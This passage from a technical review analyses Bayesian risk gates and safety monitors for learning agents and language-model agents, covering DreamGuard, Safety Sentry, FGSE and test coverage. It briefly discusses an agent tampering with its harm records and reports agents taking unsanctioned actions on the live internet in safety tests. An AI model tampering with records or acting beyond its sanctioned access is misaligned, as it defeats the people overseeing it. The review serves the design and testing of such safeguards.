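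If x = 1% and the tests are independent, all 299 tests pass about 5% of the time. If λ is 90%, failures come in long clusters, and all 299 pass 73% of the time. If λ is 100%, the probability that every test passes is 99%, however many tests there are.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports that a clean record can even justify less confidence than a record with failures. One possible reason is that an isolated failure among many successes is evidence against clustering, while an unbroken run of successes leaves that possibility open. Both papers address this by including possible correlation in the model and applying the conservative approach to priors described earlier. Spreading an agent's trials over different days, surfaces and loads also helps.

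Mitta and colleagues set the covariance between beliefs about different state-action pairs to zero, which makes the bound on risk too low when the errors are positively correlated. Suppose a plan has ten steps in different squares, each with a believed risk of 1% and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. If the errors are independent, the sum of the ten risks has a standard deviation of 3.2 points, and Cantelli's bound at 90% confidence is about 19%. If all ten errors come from the same misjudgement of how slippery the floor is, the standard deviation is 10 points and the bound is 40%.

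A model can also leave out a possible outcome, which the agent then treats as impossible until it happens. A cautious designer can add a category for any other outcome and count it as harmful. If this category and each of five known outcomes start with a count of 1, the 95% upper bound on an action's risk of harm cannot fall below 1% until the agent has tried that action 294 times.

### A world that changes

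After 1,000 harmless trials on a dry floor, a uniform prior gives a 95% upper bound of 0.30% on the risk of an accident. Suppose the floor then becomes wet and the risk jumps to 10%. A gate with a 1% ceiling on that bound would block the action only after the fifth or sixth accident, because the dry-floor trials still count in full.

The agent can discount old data by multiplying the counts from earlier trials by a number just below 1 before adding each new trial. With a factor of 299/300, the total weight of all trials never exceeds 300. After a long harmless period, the bound is then 0.99%, just under a 1% ceiling, so one accident is enough for the gate to block the action. Discounting old data faster lets the gate adapt sooner, but it makes a low bound impossible. If the total weight can't exceed 100, the bound never falls below 2.9%, so the action can't pass the 1% ceiling however safe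 it is.

*Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Parker and colleagues, 2022) lets an interval widen again when new data contradict it. As in Brorholt and colleagues' adaptive shield, each transition has a range of probabilities and a weight measured in trials. This weight, called the strength, is itself a range. Suppose the range for slipping into danger is 1% to 5%, with a strength of 10 to 1,000 trials, and the slip then occurs in 30 of 100 new trials. Because 30% is above the range, the method uses the low strength to update the upper end, which rises to (10 × 5% + 30)/110, or 27.7%. If no other transition has fallen below its range, the method uses the high strength for the lower end, which rises to 3.6%. With a strength of 1,000 throughout, the upper end would have risen only to 7.3%.

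Suilen and colleagues also cap the strength so that their method can adapt to a changing environment. They tested this on a chain of 30 states by swapping the transition probabilities partway through learning. Their method was the only one compared that found the best policy both before and after the swap, and it adapted faster with a lower cap. But their agent kept trying alternative actions at random. A gated agent may never discover that a blocked action has become safe, and it may take an accident to discover that a permitted one has become dangerous. Discounting by elapsed time as well as by trials would at least widen the interval for an action the agent has not used for months.

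### Uncertainty from neural networks

In complex environments, agents often estimate risk with a neural network, which doesn't provide the counts needed to compute an interval. A common substitute is to train an ensemble of networks, from different starting points or on different samples of the data, and treat their disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. This fails when all the networks make the same mistake. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, warn that learned safety filters can confidently classify risky, unfamiliar situations as safe.

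Many safe-learning methods use a safety critic, a network that estimates the future cost of an action. As the agent improves and accidents become rare, most recent training examples are safe, and the network may lose what it learned from earlier failures. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) addresses this by storing safe and unsafe examples separately and drawing on both throughout training.

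Another approach is to train the critic to overestimate the probability of failure. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) does this by raising the estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lowering those for recorded actions. But a policy learns to be safer from differences between estimates. If three actions have true failure probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60%, and the critic adds 90 points to each with a maximum of 100%, all three estimates become 100% and the policy can't learn from them which action is safer.

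The Uncertain Safety Critic of Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, concentrates pessimism where the critic is uncertain and the predicted cost is high. For each stored example, it computes an uncertainty score

u = g × (sum of g_i g_i over the batch + a small constant)^(−1) × g.

g describes how the critic's output would change if each of its parameters changed slightly, and g_i is the same quantity for each of the other examples in the batch. With a single parameter, u is g² divided by the sum of the g_i² and the constant. This score is low if many other examples depend on the same parameters and high if few do. The weight on the pessimism term is log(1 + u), doubled when the predicted cost is above the batch average.

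After each update, the method takes the most uncertain examples and estimates their costs from nearby examples that the critic is confident about. It then trains the critic on these artificial costs while limiting how much its predictions can change. This makes the estimates more precise without any new evidence about danger, so they could be wrong near a sudden boundary such as a cliff edge.

Bethell and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks with cars, a robot arm and a running robot. The table gives average reward and cost per episode.

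| Task | No safety critic | Ordinary critic | Conservative critic | Uncertain Safety Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 6.57 / 1.05 | 6.60 / 1.02 | 6.56 / 1.03 | 6.55 / 0.96 |
| CarGoal2 | 8.74 / 5.36 | 7.54 / 5.65 | 8.65 / 5.28 | 8.84 / 5.05 |
| CarButton1 | 6.20 / 9.50 | 5.12 / 5.96 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.38 / 6.01 |
| CarButton2 | 7.51 / 10.30 | 2.48 / 4.04 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 7.69 / 6.32 |
| FetchReach | −4.36 / 8.19 | 1.98 / 3.18 | −1.53 / 3.91 | 3.92 / 3.20 |
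| HalfCheetah | 5.71 / 21.82 | 3.19 / 0.32 | 4.13 / 2.71 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

The new critic often combines high reward with low cost. But the headline reduction in safety violations of about 40% matches the comparison with an agent that has no safety critic. The ordinary critic had a lower cost than the new one on both CarButton tasks, and so did the conservative critic on CarButton1. Many of the differences are small relative to the reported spread. On CarGoal2, for instance, the costs are 5.05 ± 1.27 for the new critic and 5.28 ± 1.44 for the conservative one.

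The evidence that the method preserves the learning signal is stronger, though it comes from one task. On CarGoal2, the error in its critic's cost gradient was 0.10, compared with 0.58 for the ordinary critic and 1.95 for the conservative one. *SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) has a similar goal but changes the policy's updates instead of the critic. It computes each update at slightly altered parameters, which gives more influence to rare unsafe actions and less to actions that are already safe.

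Neither method turns a network's output into a bound with known coverage. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* comes closer by using the filter's observed prediction errors to adjust when the filter switches to a safer policy. In adaptive conformal inference, intervals widen after an error and narrow slightly after a correct prediction, which keeps the long-run error rate near a target. The method needs no prior and can adapt to a changing environment, but it gives no guarantee about any single decision.

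### When the record of harm is wrong

An agent learns about harm only through records, which may be incomplete. Suppose an action causes harm on 2% of trials, but the sensor that records harm misses half the cases. After 10,000 trials with 100 recorded harms, the 95% upper bound is about 1.2%. More data will narrow the interval around 1%, the rate of recorded harm.

Bengio and colleagues analyse this problem with two hypotheses that make the same predictions except that the harm variable means harm has occurred under the first and that the system has recorded harm under the second. While the recording works, no observation can separate them, so the ratio of their posteriors stays equal to the ratio of their priors. When the recording first fails, the data match the second hypothesis, and its posterior tends to rise, perhaps dramatically. If the two start out equally probable and an unrecorded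 accident has a probability of 1% under the first and 100% under the second, one such accident raises the posterior of the second to 99%.

The proposed remedy is to set α small enough that both hypotheses are very likely to remain in the plausible set until the first failure. If the first hypothesis counts tampering with the records as harm, the gate can then block an action that would lead to tampering. This only protects against tampering the agent can foresee as a result of its own actions. Independent checks on a sample of trials are a better defence against a sensor that breaks by itself. If these checks show that the sensor catches at least half of all harms, the designer can double the bound.

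### Testing coverage before relying on a gate

A designer can test coverage by choosing a true risk, simulating many datasets from it, and counting how often the upper bound falls below that risk. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) does this in two stages with 95% intervals. The first stage used 1,000 datasets with different plausible true values, and about 5% of the intervals missed. That rate would still be possible if the interval nearly always missed for a few values. The second stage therefore simulated 1,000 new datasets for each of 20 values that had been missed. The intervals missed each value between 37 and 54 times, and 4.49% of the time overall.

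A test of a gate should include true risks to which the prior assigns low probability, especially those just above the ceiling. It should also run the whole procedure, including the search over actions, the repeated checks and any discounting, and count how many of the permitted actions are too dangerous. Averaging over all actions can hide failures on the dangerous ones, as it did for Bengio and colleagues' bandit.

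Simulated trials are easy to run, but they rely on the designer's assumptions about independence, missing outcomes and drift. Checking those assumptions requires real trials, and a great many of them when harms are rare. Suppose the designer wants 95% confidence that at most 5% of the actions a gate permits have a risk above 0.1%. With a uniform prior, the designer needs to test 58 randomly chosen permitted actions and find none above that risk. Each action needs nearly 3,000 harmless trials to show this with 95% confidence, so the full test takes about 174,000 trials, and some of the 58 actions could still be riskier than they appear.

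## Risk gates for language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses the actions. It reads files, searches the web, runs code and sends messages by calling software tools. A gate for such an agent must still decide whether the next action is safe enough, but it cannot rely on most of what made the bound easy to compute on the slippery grid.

The robot returned to many of the grid's 400 squares, but a language-model agent is almost never in the same state twice, because its state includes the whole conversation so far and the contents of every system it can reach. If the gate held a separate belief for each state and action, as RCRL does, nearly every count would be zero, and with a uniform prior nearly every 95% upper bound on risk would stay at 95%. Grouping similar actions gives larger counts but mixes very different risks. *SAFETY SENTRY*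 (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) points out that many guards give the same "unsafe" label to writing a scratch file and to deleting all users' home folders.

Harm is also harder to define. A designer can mark an unsafe square on a map, but "leaking confidential data" needs interpretation. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu et al., 2026) describes an agent that finds an internal file, moves it into a workspace folder and later creates a public link to it. Each step looks routine, but together they expose the file. Designers therefore have people or language models label past actions, then train another model on those labels to score new actions.

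### One score and no interval

A single trained network's estimate that an action carries a 10% risk doesn't show whether other models that fit the labelled data equally well would give the same estimate or estimates ranging from 1% to 19%.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) explains this with the standard formula that splits total uncertainty into the average uncertainty within each plausible model and the disagreement between models, which is the epistemic part. A deployed language model has one set of trained weights, so the disagreement term is zero and the formula counts missing knowledge as chance. Ensembles are one way to approximate the disagreement term. Lin, Lan and colleagues also discuss a proposal that every component of an agent should output a posterior instead of a single score, and they found no agent system that does this in the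 papers they collected.

Two further papers describe related gates. In *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026), a small language model acts by default and passes uncertain decisions to a larger one. *When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Falsification-Gated Self-Evolution (FGSE), which tests lessons from past tasks before an agent stores them.

| Gate | What it compares with a threshold | How the designer sets the threshold |
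|---|---|---|
| DreamGuard | Two risk scores | From the scores of safe runs, to limit false alarms |
| Safety Sentry | The probability of "execute" relative to "ask" | By hand |
| ReDAct | The small model's uncertainty about its action | To reach a target number of calls to the larger model |
| FGSE | The observed failure rate in tests | As a fixed limit, 5% by default |

All four compare a point value with a threshold. None uses the upper end of an interval, although FGSE includes a theorem about a version that does. Only FGSE's threshold is a limit on how often something goes wrong.

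### DreamGuard: pass, hold or block

DreamGuard checks each action before the agent takes it. Its inputs are the task instruction, the history of actions and observations, and the proposed action. A small language model converts this text into vectors. A recurrent network, which keeps a fixed-size summary of the run, then predicts the state that would follow the action.

DreamGuard uses this prediction to compute two scores between 0 and 1. The hazard score estimates whether the action would cause harm immediately, and the prefix-risk score estimates whether the run is heading towards harm. In training, the prefix-risk label is 1 at the harmful step and the step before it, and decays exponentially for earlier steps. A step three steps before the harm therefore has a label below 1, so the prefix-risk score is not the probability of harm within a set number of steps.

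DreamGuard smooths the prefix-risk score in two ways, with a running average and with an average over recent steps. It combines both with the hazard score. Leaving out the weights, the formula is

S = 1 − (1 − hazard)(1 − running average)(1 − recent average).

With values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3, S is 0.56. This formula gives the right probability for three independent causes of harm, but both averages come from the same prefix-risk scores, so it counts that evidence twice. A designer can therefore use S to rank runs by danger, but not as a probability.

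DreamGuard blocks the action if the hazard score reaches one threshold. Otherwise, it holds the action if S reaches a second threshold, which interrupts the run and triggers a cautious response. To set the hold threshold, the designer records the highest S in each of n safe runs, sorts these values from lowest to highest, and picks the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the permitted rate of false alarms. With 99 safe runs and α = 5%, this is the 95th value, and a new safe run from the same source has at most a 5% chance of exceeding it. With fewer than 19 runs at the same α, the calculated position is greater than n, so DreamGuard uses the highest value and the chance of a false alarm can exceed 5%.

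This coverage guarantee applies only to false alarms. It does not limit how many dangerous actions pass, so a gate that never stopped anything would satisfy it.

Lin, Yu and colleagues trained and calibrated DreamGuard on SafetyDrift, a set of runs in which danger builds up over several steps. They applied the same thresholds to three other test sets, which mainly contain immediate dangers such as data leaks and instructions an attacker has hidden in material the agent reads.

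| Test set | Unsafe runs caught | Safe runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% |

The false-alarm rate is eight times as high on AgentDojo as on SafetyDrift, because the guarantee applies only to runs like those used for calibration. A competing guard, AgentDoG-1.5, caught almost as many unsafe runs on AgentDojo (76.6%) with a lower false-alarm rate (19.6%).

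Even the SafetyDrift result is uncertain. All seven guards' catch rates are multiples of 1/27, which suggests that the test contained only 27 unsafe runs and that DreamGuard missed one. If so, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate, with a uniform prior, is about 16%. In a live test with GPT-5.1 as the agent, DreamGuard reached a safety rate of 72.9%, the highest of the guards compared, while the agent kept 90.4% of its usefulness on harmless tasks.

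### Safety Sentry: execute, ask or refuse

Safety Sentry is a language model with about 4 billion parameters that reviews each action an agent proposes. It also receives the user's request, the type of application, the earlier steps, and sometimes a note on the user's preferences. A cautious user might want to confirm every permanent change, while another may have approved some of these changes in advance.

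The model assigns probabilities p_E, p_A and p_R to "execute", "ask" and "refuse". If "refuse" is the most probable, it refuses. Otherwise it calculates

q = p_E / (p_E + p_A)

and executes the action if q is at least the threshold τ, or asks the user if it is not. With p_E = 0.50, p_A = 0.30 and p_R = 0.20, q is 0.625. At τ = 0.68 Safety Sentry asks, and at τ = 0.60 it executes.

The formula leaves out p_R when "refuse" is not the most probable option. If the probabilities are 0.50, 0.01 and 0.49, q is 0.98, so Safety Sentry executes the action even at τ = 0.95, although refusing was almost as probable as executing. A designer could prevent this by sending every action with a substantial p_R to the user.

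Chen and colleagues collected 9,203 steps, some from agents working on real office software and the rest from existing test sets. Two language models labelled each step, and the researchers settled disagreements. They kept 1,436 steps for testing, checked all of them, and held out an email service entirely.

| Result | Main test set | Held-out email service |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions overall | 91.0% | 85.4% |
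| Actions to refuse that it refused | 92.7% | 93.5% |
| Safe actions it asked about | 5.0% | 16.5% |
| Actions needing a question that it executed | 5.0% | 7.7% |

The best general-purpose model in the comparison, Claude Opus 4.7, was correct on 72.7% of the main test set. It was not trained on these labels, so some of the gap reflects how well each model has learned the labelling rules. The scores measure agreement with the labellers, not how much harm the guard prevents.

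Chen and colleagues chose τ = 0.68 for the main results because it gave the lowest sum of needless and missed questions on the test set itself. They report similar results with τ = 0.65, which they chose on separate data. The sum gives needless and missed questions equal weight. For a password manager, where a missed question could expose every account, a designer should give missed questions more weight and set τ higher.

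### How asking changes the cost of a wide interval

A gate that can only permit or refuse will block a harmless action if the interval on its estimated risk is wide, and the agent loses the action's whole benefit and the chance to learn from it. Letting the agent ask a person for approval may reduce that loss to a short interruption.

Suppose an action is worth 10 if it is harmless and costs 1,000 if it causes harm, and asking costs 1. Suppose also that the person always recognises the harmful cases. With a probability p of harm, the expected values are

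- 10 − 1,010p for executing,
- 9 − 10p for asking,
- 0 for refusing.

Asking a person is best for any risk p between 0.1% and 90%. An interval of 1% to 50% is therefore narrow enough for the gate to select asking. The person's answer may also provide information about similar actions.

Chen and colleagues warn that routine interruptions train users to approve even the most consequential requests. If the user approves one harmful action in five, the value of asking falls to 9 − 210p. Asking is then best only when p is between 0.125% and 4.3%, and above that the gate should refuse. Too many questions can therefore narrow the range in which asking is useful. At Safety Sentry's error rate on the email service, an agent that took 100 safe actions would interrupt its user about 16 times.

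ReDAct passes uncertain decisions to a larger model instead of a person. It measures the small model's uncertainty from the probabilities of the words in its chosen action. In a test on 2,411 steps that another language model had marked as right or wrong, a wrong step had a higher uncertainty than a right one about 70% of the time. On simulated household tasks, one small model succeeded in 68.3% of attempts alone and in 80.8% when its uncertain decisions were passed to GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 alone succeeded in 78.3%. Passing decisions on at random raised the small model's success rate to 77.0%, so most of the gain came from using the larger model at all rather than from using uncertainty to choose when.

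### Why good scores at each step are not enough

A confidence score is calibrated if, for example, 80% of predictions with a score of 80% are correct. Lin, Lan and colleagues show that calibrated scores for every step don't give a calibrated score for the whole run. Suppose a run has two steps, and both succeed if a fair coin lands heads and fail if it lands tails. A confidence of 50% is right for each step. Multiplying the two gives 25%, but the run succeeds half the time. If instead the first step succeeds on heads and the second on tails, the product is still 25%, but the run never succeeds.

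For a gate, the danger depends on whether the harm takes one step or several. If any one step can cause it, Boole's inequality still limits the total risk, as long as each step's risk is estimated correctly. If an attack needs three actions, the gate has three chances to stop it. If the gate misses each action 5% of the time, the attack succeeds once in 8,000 attempts when the misses are independent, but once in 20 when they all come from the same blind spot.

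Lin, Lan and colleagues tested four models in three experiments, with runs of up to 50 steps, and found that errors at different steps were related. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number.

Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence late in the run. Suppose an agent always states 70% confidence, but 80% of its runs succeed when judged at an early checkpoint and 60% at a late one. If the two checkpoints have equal weight, the average success rate is 70% and the agent looks perfectly calibrated. A gate that relied on that confidence would be too lenient late in the run, so designers should test calibration separately at each stage.

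### Tempering a language model's probabilities

Dixon (2026), in *Belief at Risk*, keeps the Bayesian belief but lets a language model supply the evidence. The agent considers a fixed list of hidden states. At each step, it predicts the next belief from the previous one and a table of transition probabilities. The language model then reads the new evidence and assigns a probability q(s) to each state s. The updated belief in s is proportional to

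predicted belief in s × q(s)^η,

where η is a trust exponent between 0 and 1. At η = 0 the filter ignores the language model, and at η = 1 it uses the model's probabilities in full.

Suppose the filter predicts a 10% chance that a situation is dangerous and the language model outputs 80%. The updated belief in danger is 31% at η = 1, 18% at η = 0.5 and 10% at η = 0. Lowering η therefore protects against an overconfident model, but it also weakens correct warnings, so it does not always make a gate more cautious.

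The filter also treats the language model's answer as new evidence even if it only repeats what the filter already predicted. If both assign danger a 10% probability, the update at η = 1 lowers the filter's estimate to 1.2%. This would be right for two independent sources, but not if the language model's 10% came from the same background knowledge as the filter's.

Dixon acknowledges that the method is not fully Bayesian, because the designer fixes η and the transition table in advance. A fully Bayesian version would put priors on both, which could also provide an interval for each belief. His proposed risk measure multiplies the belief's uncertainty by a factor for how much the belief has changed and by the average size of severe losses. A completely certain agent therefore scores zero even when it is wrong, although Dixon warns that a confident but mistaken agent can be high risk. He applies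 the method to stock-market data, where the hidden states are conditions such as "neutral" and "crisis", so the study does not show how it would work as a gate on software tools.

### Priors for deciding whether to look further

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) gives the agent explicit probabilities before it decides whether to gather more information. In the simplest task, one of several boxes contains a prize. The agent can commit to a box or check one first, and each check multiplies its eventual reward by γ. The best policy is to commit once a box's probability of containing the prize is above γ, and otherwise to check the most likely box.

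For example, suppose three boxes have a 60%, 30% and 10% chance of holding the prize. At γ = 0.9, committing at once is worth 0.60, while checking boxes until the agent is sure of the prize's location is worth 0.864. At γ = 0.5, checking reduces the prize's discounted value too much, so the agent should commit immediately.

For a factual question, the agent can answer from memory or search first. It should search if its chance of being right after a search, multiplied by γ, is at least its chance of being right without one. Ding and colleagues ask the model for its confidence and then correct that confidence with isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing curve that maps stated confidence to observed accuracy. On a set of questions about obscure facts, this reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 61.8 percentage points to 2.9.

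A risk gate could use the same correction, and the original error of 61.8 points is a strong reason not to use a model's stated confidence directly. But even an error of 2.9 points is larger than a 1% ceiling, and correcting estimates of rare harms would require many recorded harms. Ding and colleagues use single estimates for these probabilities, without intervals. The costs in their tasks are time and money, so a wrong decision to explore does no lasting damage.

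### Testing a change before the agent keeps it

FGSE comes closest to the Bayesian gate because it can run repeated trials. Some agents write down lessons from completed tasks and reuse them. One lesson might be to fill in both an outbound and a return date when a user requests a round trip. If the agent applies the lesson without checking that the user requested a round trip, it may book return flights for people who want to travel one way.

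FGSE adds a proposed lesson temporarily and tests it with three kinds of probe. By default, 8 probes check whether the lesson helps on similar tasks, 16 are designed to break it, and 16 check that the agent can still do what it could do before. The agent keeps the lesson if it improves the average score by at least 3 percentage points, fails in at most 5% of the probes designed to break it, and lowers the average score on old tasks by at most 1 point.

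One failure in 16 probes is 6.25%, above the 5% limit, so a lesson can pass only with no failures. Passing is weak evidence that its failure rate is below 5%, because a lesson that fails 10% of the time still has an 18.5% chance of passing all 16 probes.

The theorem of Tang and colleagues covers a stricter rule, which accepts a lesson only if an upper confidence bound on its failure rate is at most 5%. It uses a bound based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far an observed rate q is from a possible true rate p:

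kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

In its standard form, the upper bound at confidence 1 − α after n independent probes is the largest p for which n × kl(q‖p) is at most ln(1/α). With no failures, q is 0 and the divergence reduces to −ln(1 − p). The condition becomes

−n ln(1 − p) ≤ ln(1/α), and therefore p ≤ 1 − α^(1/n).

This KL bound has the same form as the Bayesian bound for harmless trials, except that the uniform prior adds one trial. For 16 clean probes at 95% confidence, the KL bound is 17.1% and the Bayesian bound is 16.2%. The KL bound first falls below 5% after 59 clean probes. FGSE considers up to three lessons per task and measures three quantities for each. If the designer splits the 5% error probability equally among these nine quantities, a lesson needs 102 clean probes to bring its bounds below 5%.

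The theorem also requires randomly drawn probes that were not used to refine the lesson. FGSE instead picks the probes predicted to be most difficult. This is a sensible way to find faults, but the failure rate then describes those difficult cases, not the agent's normal work.

In the experiments, 3.6% of the lessons the agent kept were harmful, compared with 10.6% without the probes designed to break them. In one run, the 104 accepted lessons had an average failure rate of 1.28%, but under the default settings of 16 probes and a 5% limit, it would have to be zero. That run must have used more probes or a looser limit.

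### From 122 test runs to one agent's risk

Business Standard (2026) reported in *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* that the UK's AI Security Institute had recorded unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. With a uniform prior, the posterior for the rate of such runs is Beta(11, 113). Its mean is 8.9%, and its middle 90% runs from 5.1% to 13.4%.

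A gate with a 10% ceiling would allow another such run if it used only the mean. It would block the run if it required 95% confidence that the rate is below 10%, because the posterior probability of that is only about 70%.

The Beta calculation assumes the same probability of an incident in every run, but the 122 runs pooled different models and test conditions. Suppose, for illustration, that two agents had 61 runs each and one caused all 10 incidents. Its posterior mean would be 17.5%, and the other's would be 1.6%. The pooled interval contains neither figure. More pooled runs would narrow the interval around an average that is wrong for both agents.

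A test that gives an agent a strong reason to go online may produce far more incidents than ordinary office work, and an agent with different tools or instructions may behave differently. The incident figure also counts runs rather than actions, so a gate that checks each action can't use it directly.

Computing a separate interval for each agent and condition would avoid mixing them but leave few runs in each group. The agent with no incidents in 61 runs would have a 95% upper bound of 4.7%. To bring that bound below 1%, its designers would need 298 runs without an incident from that agent alone, under conditions like those of its intended use.
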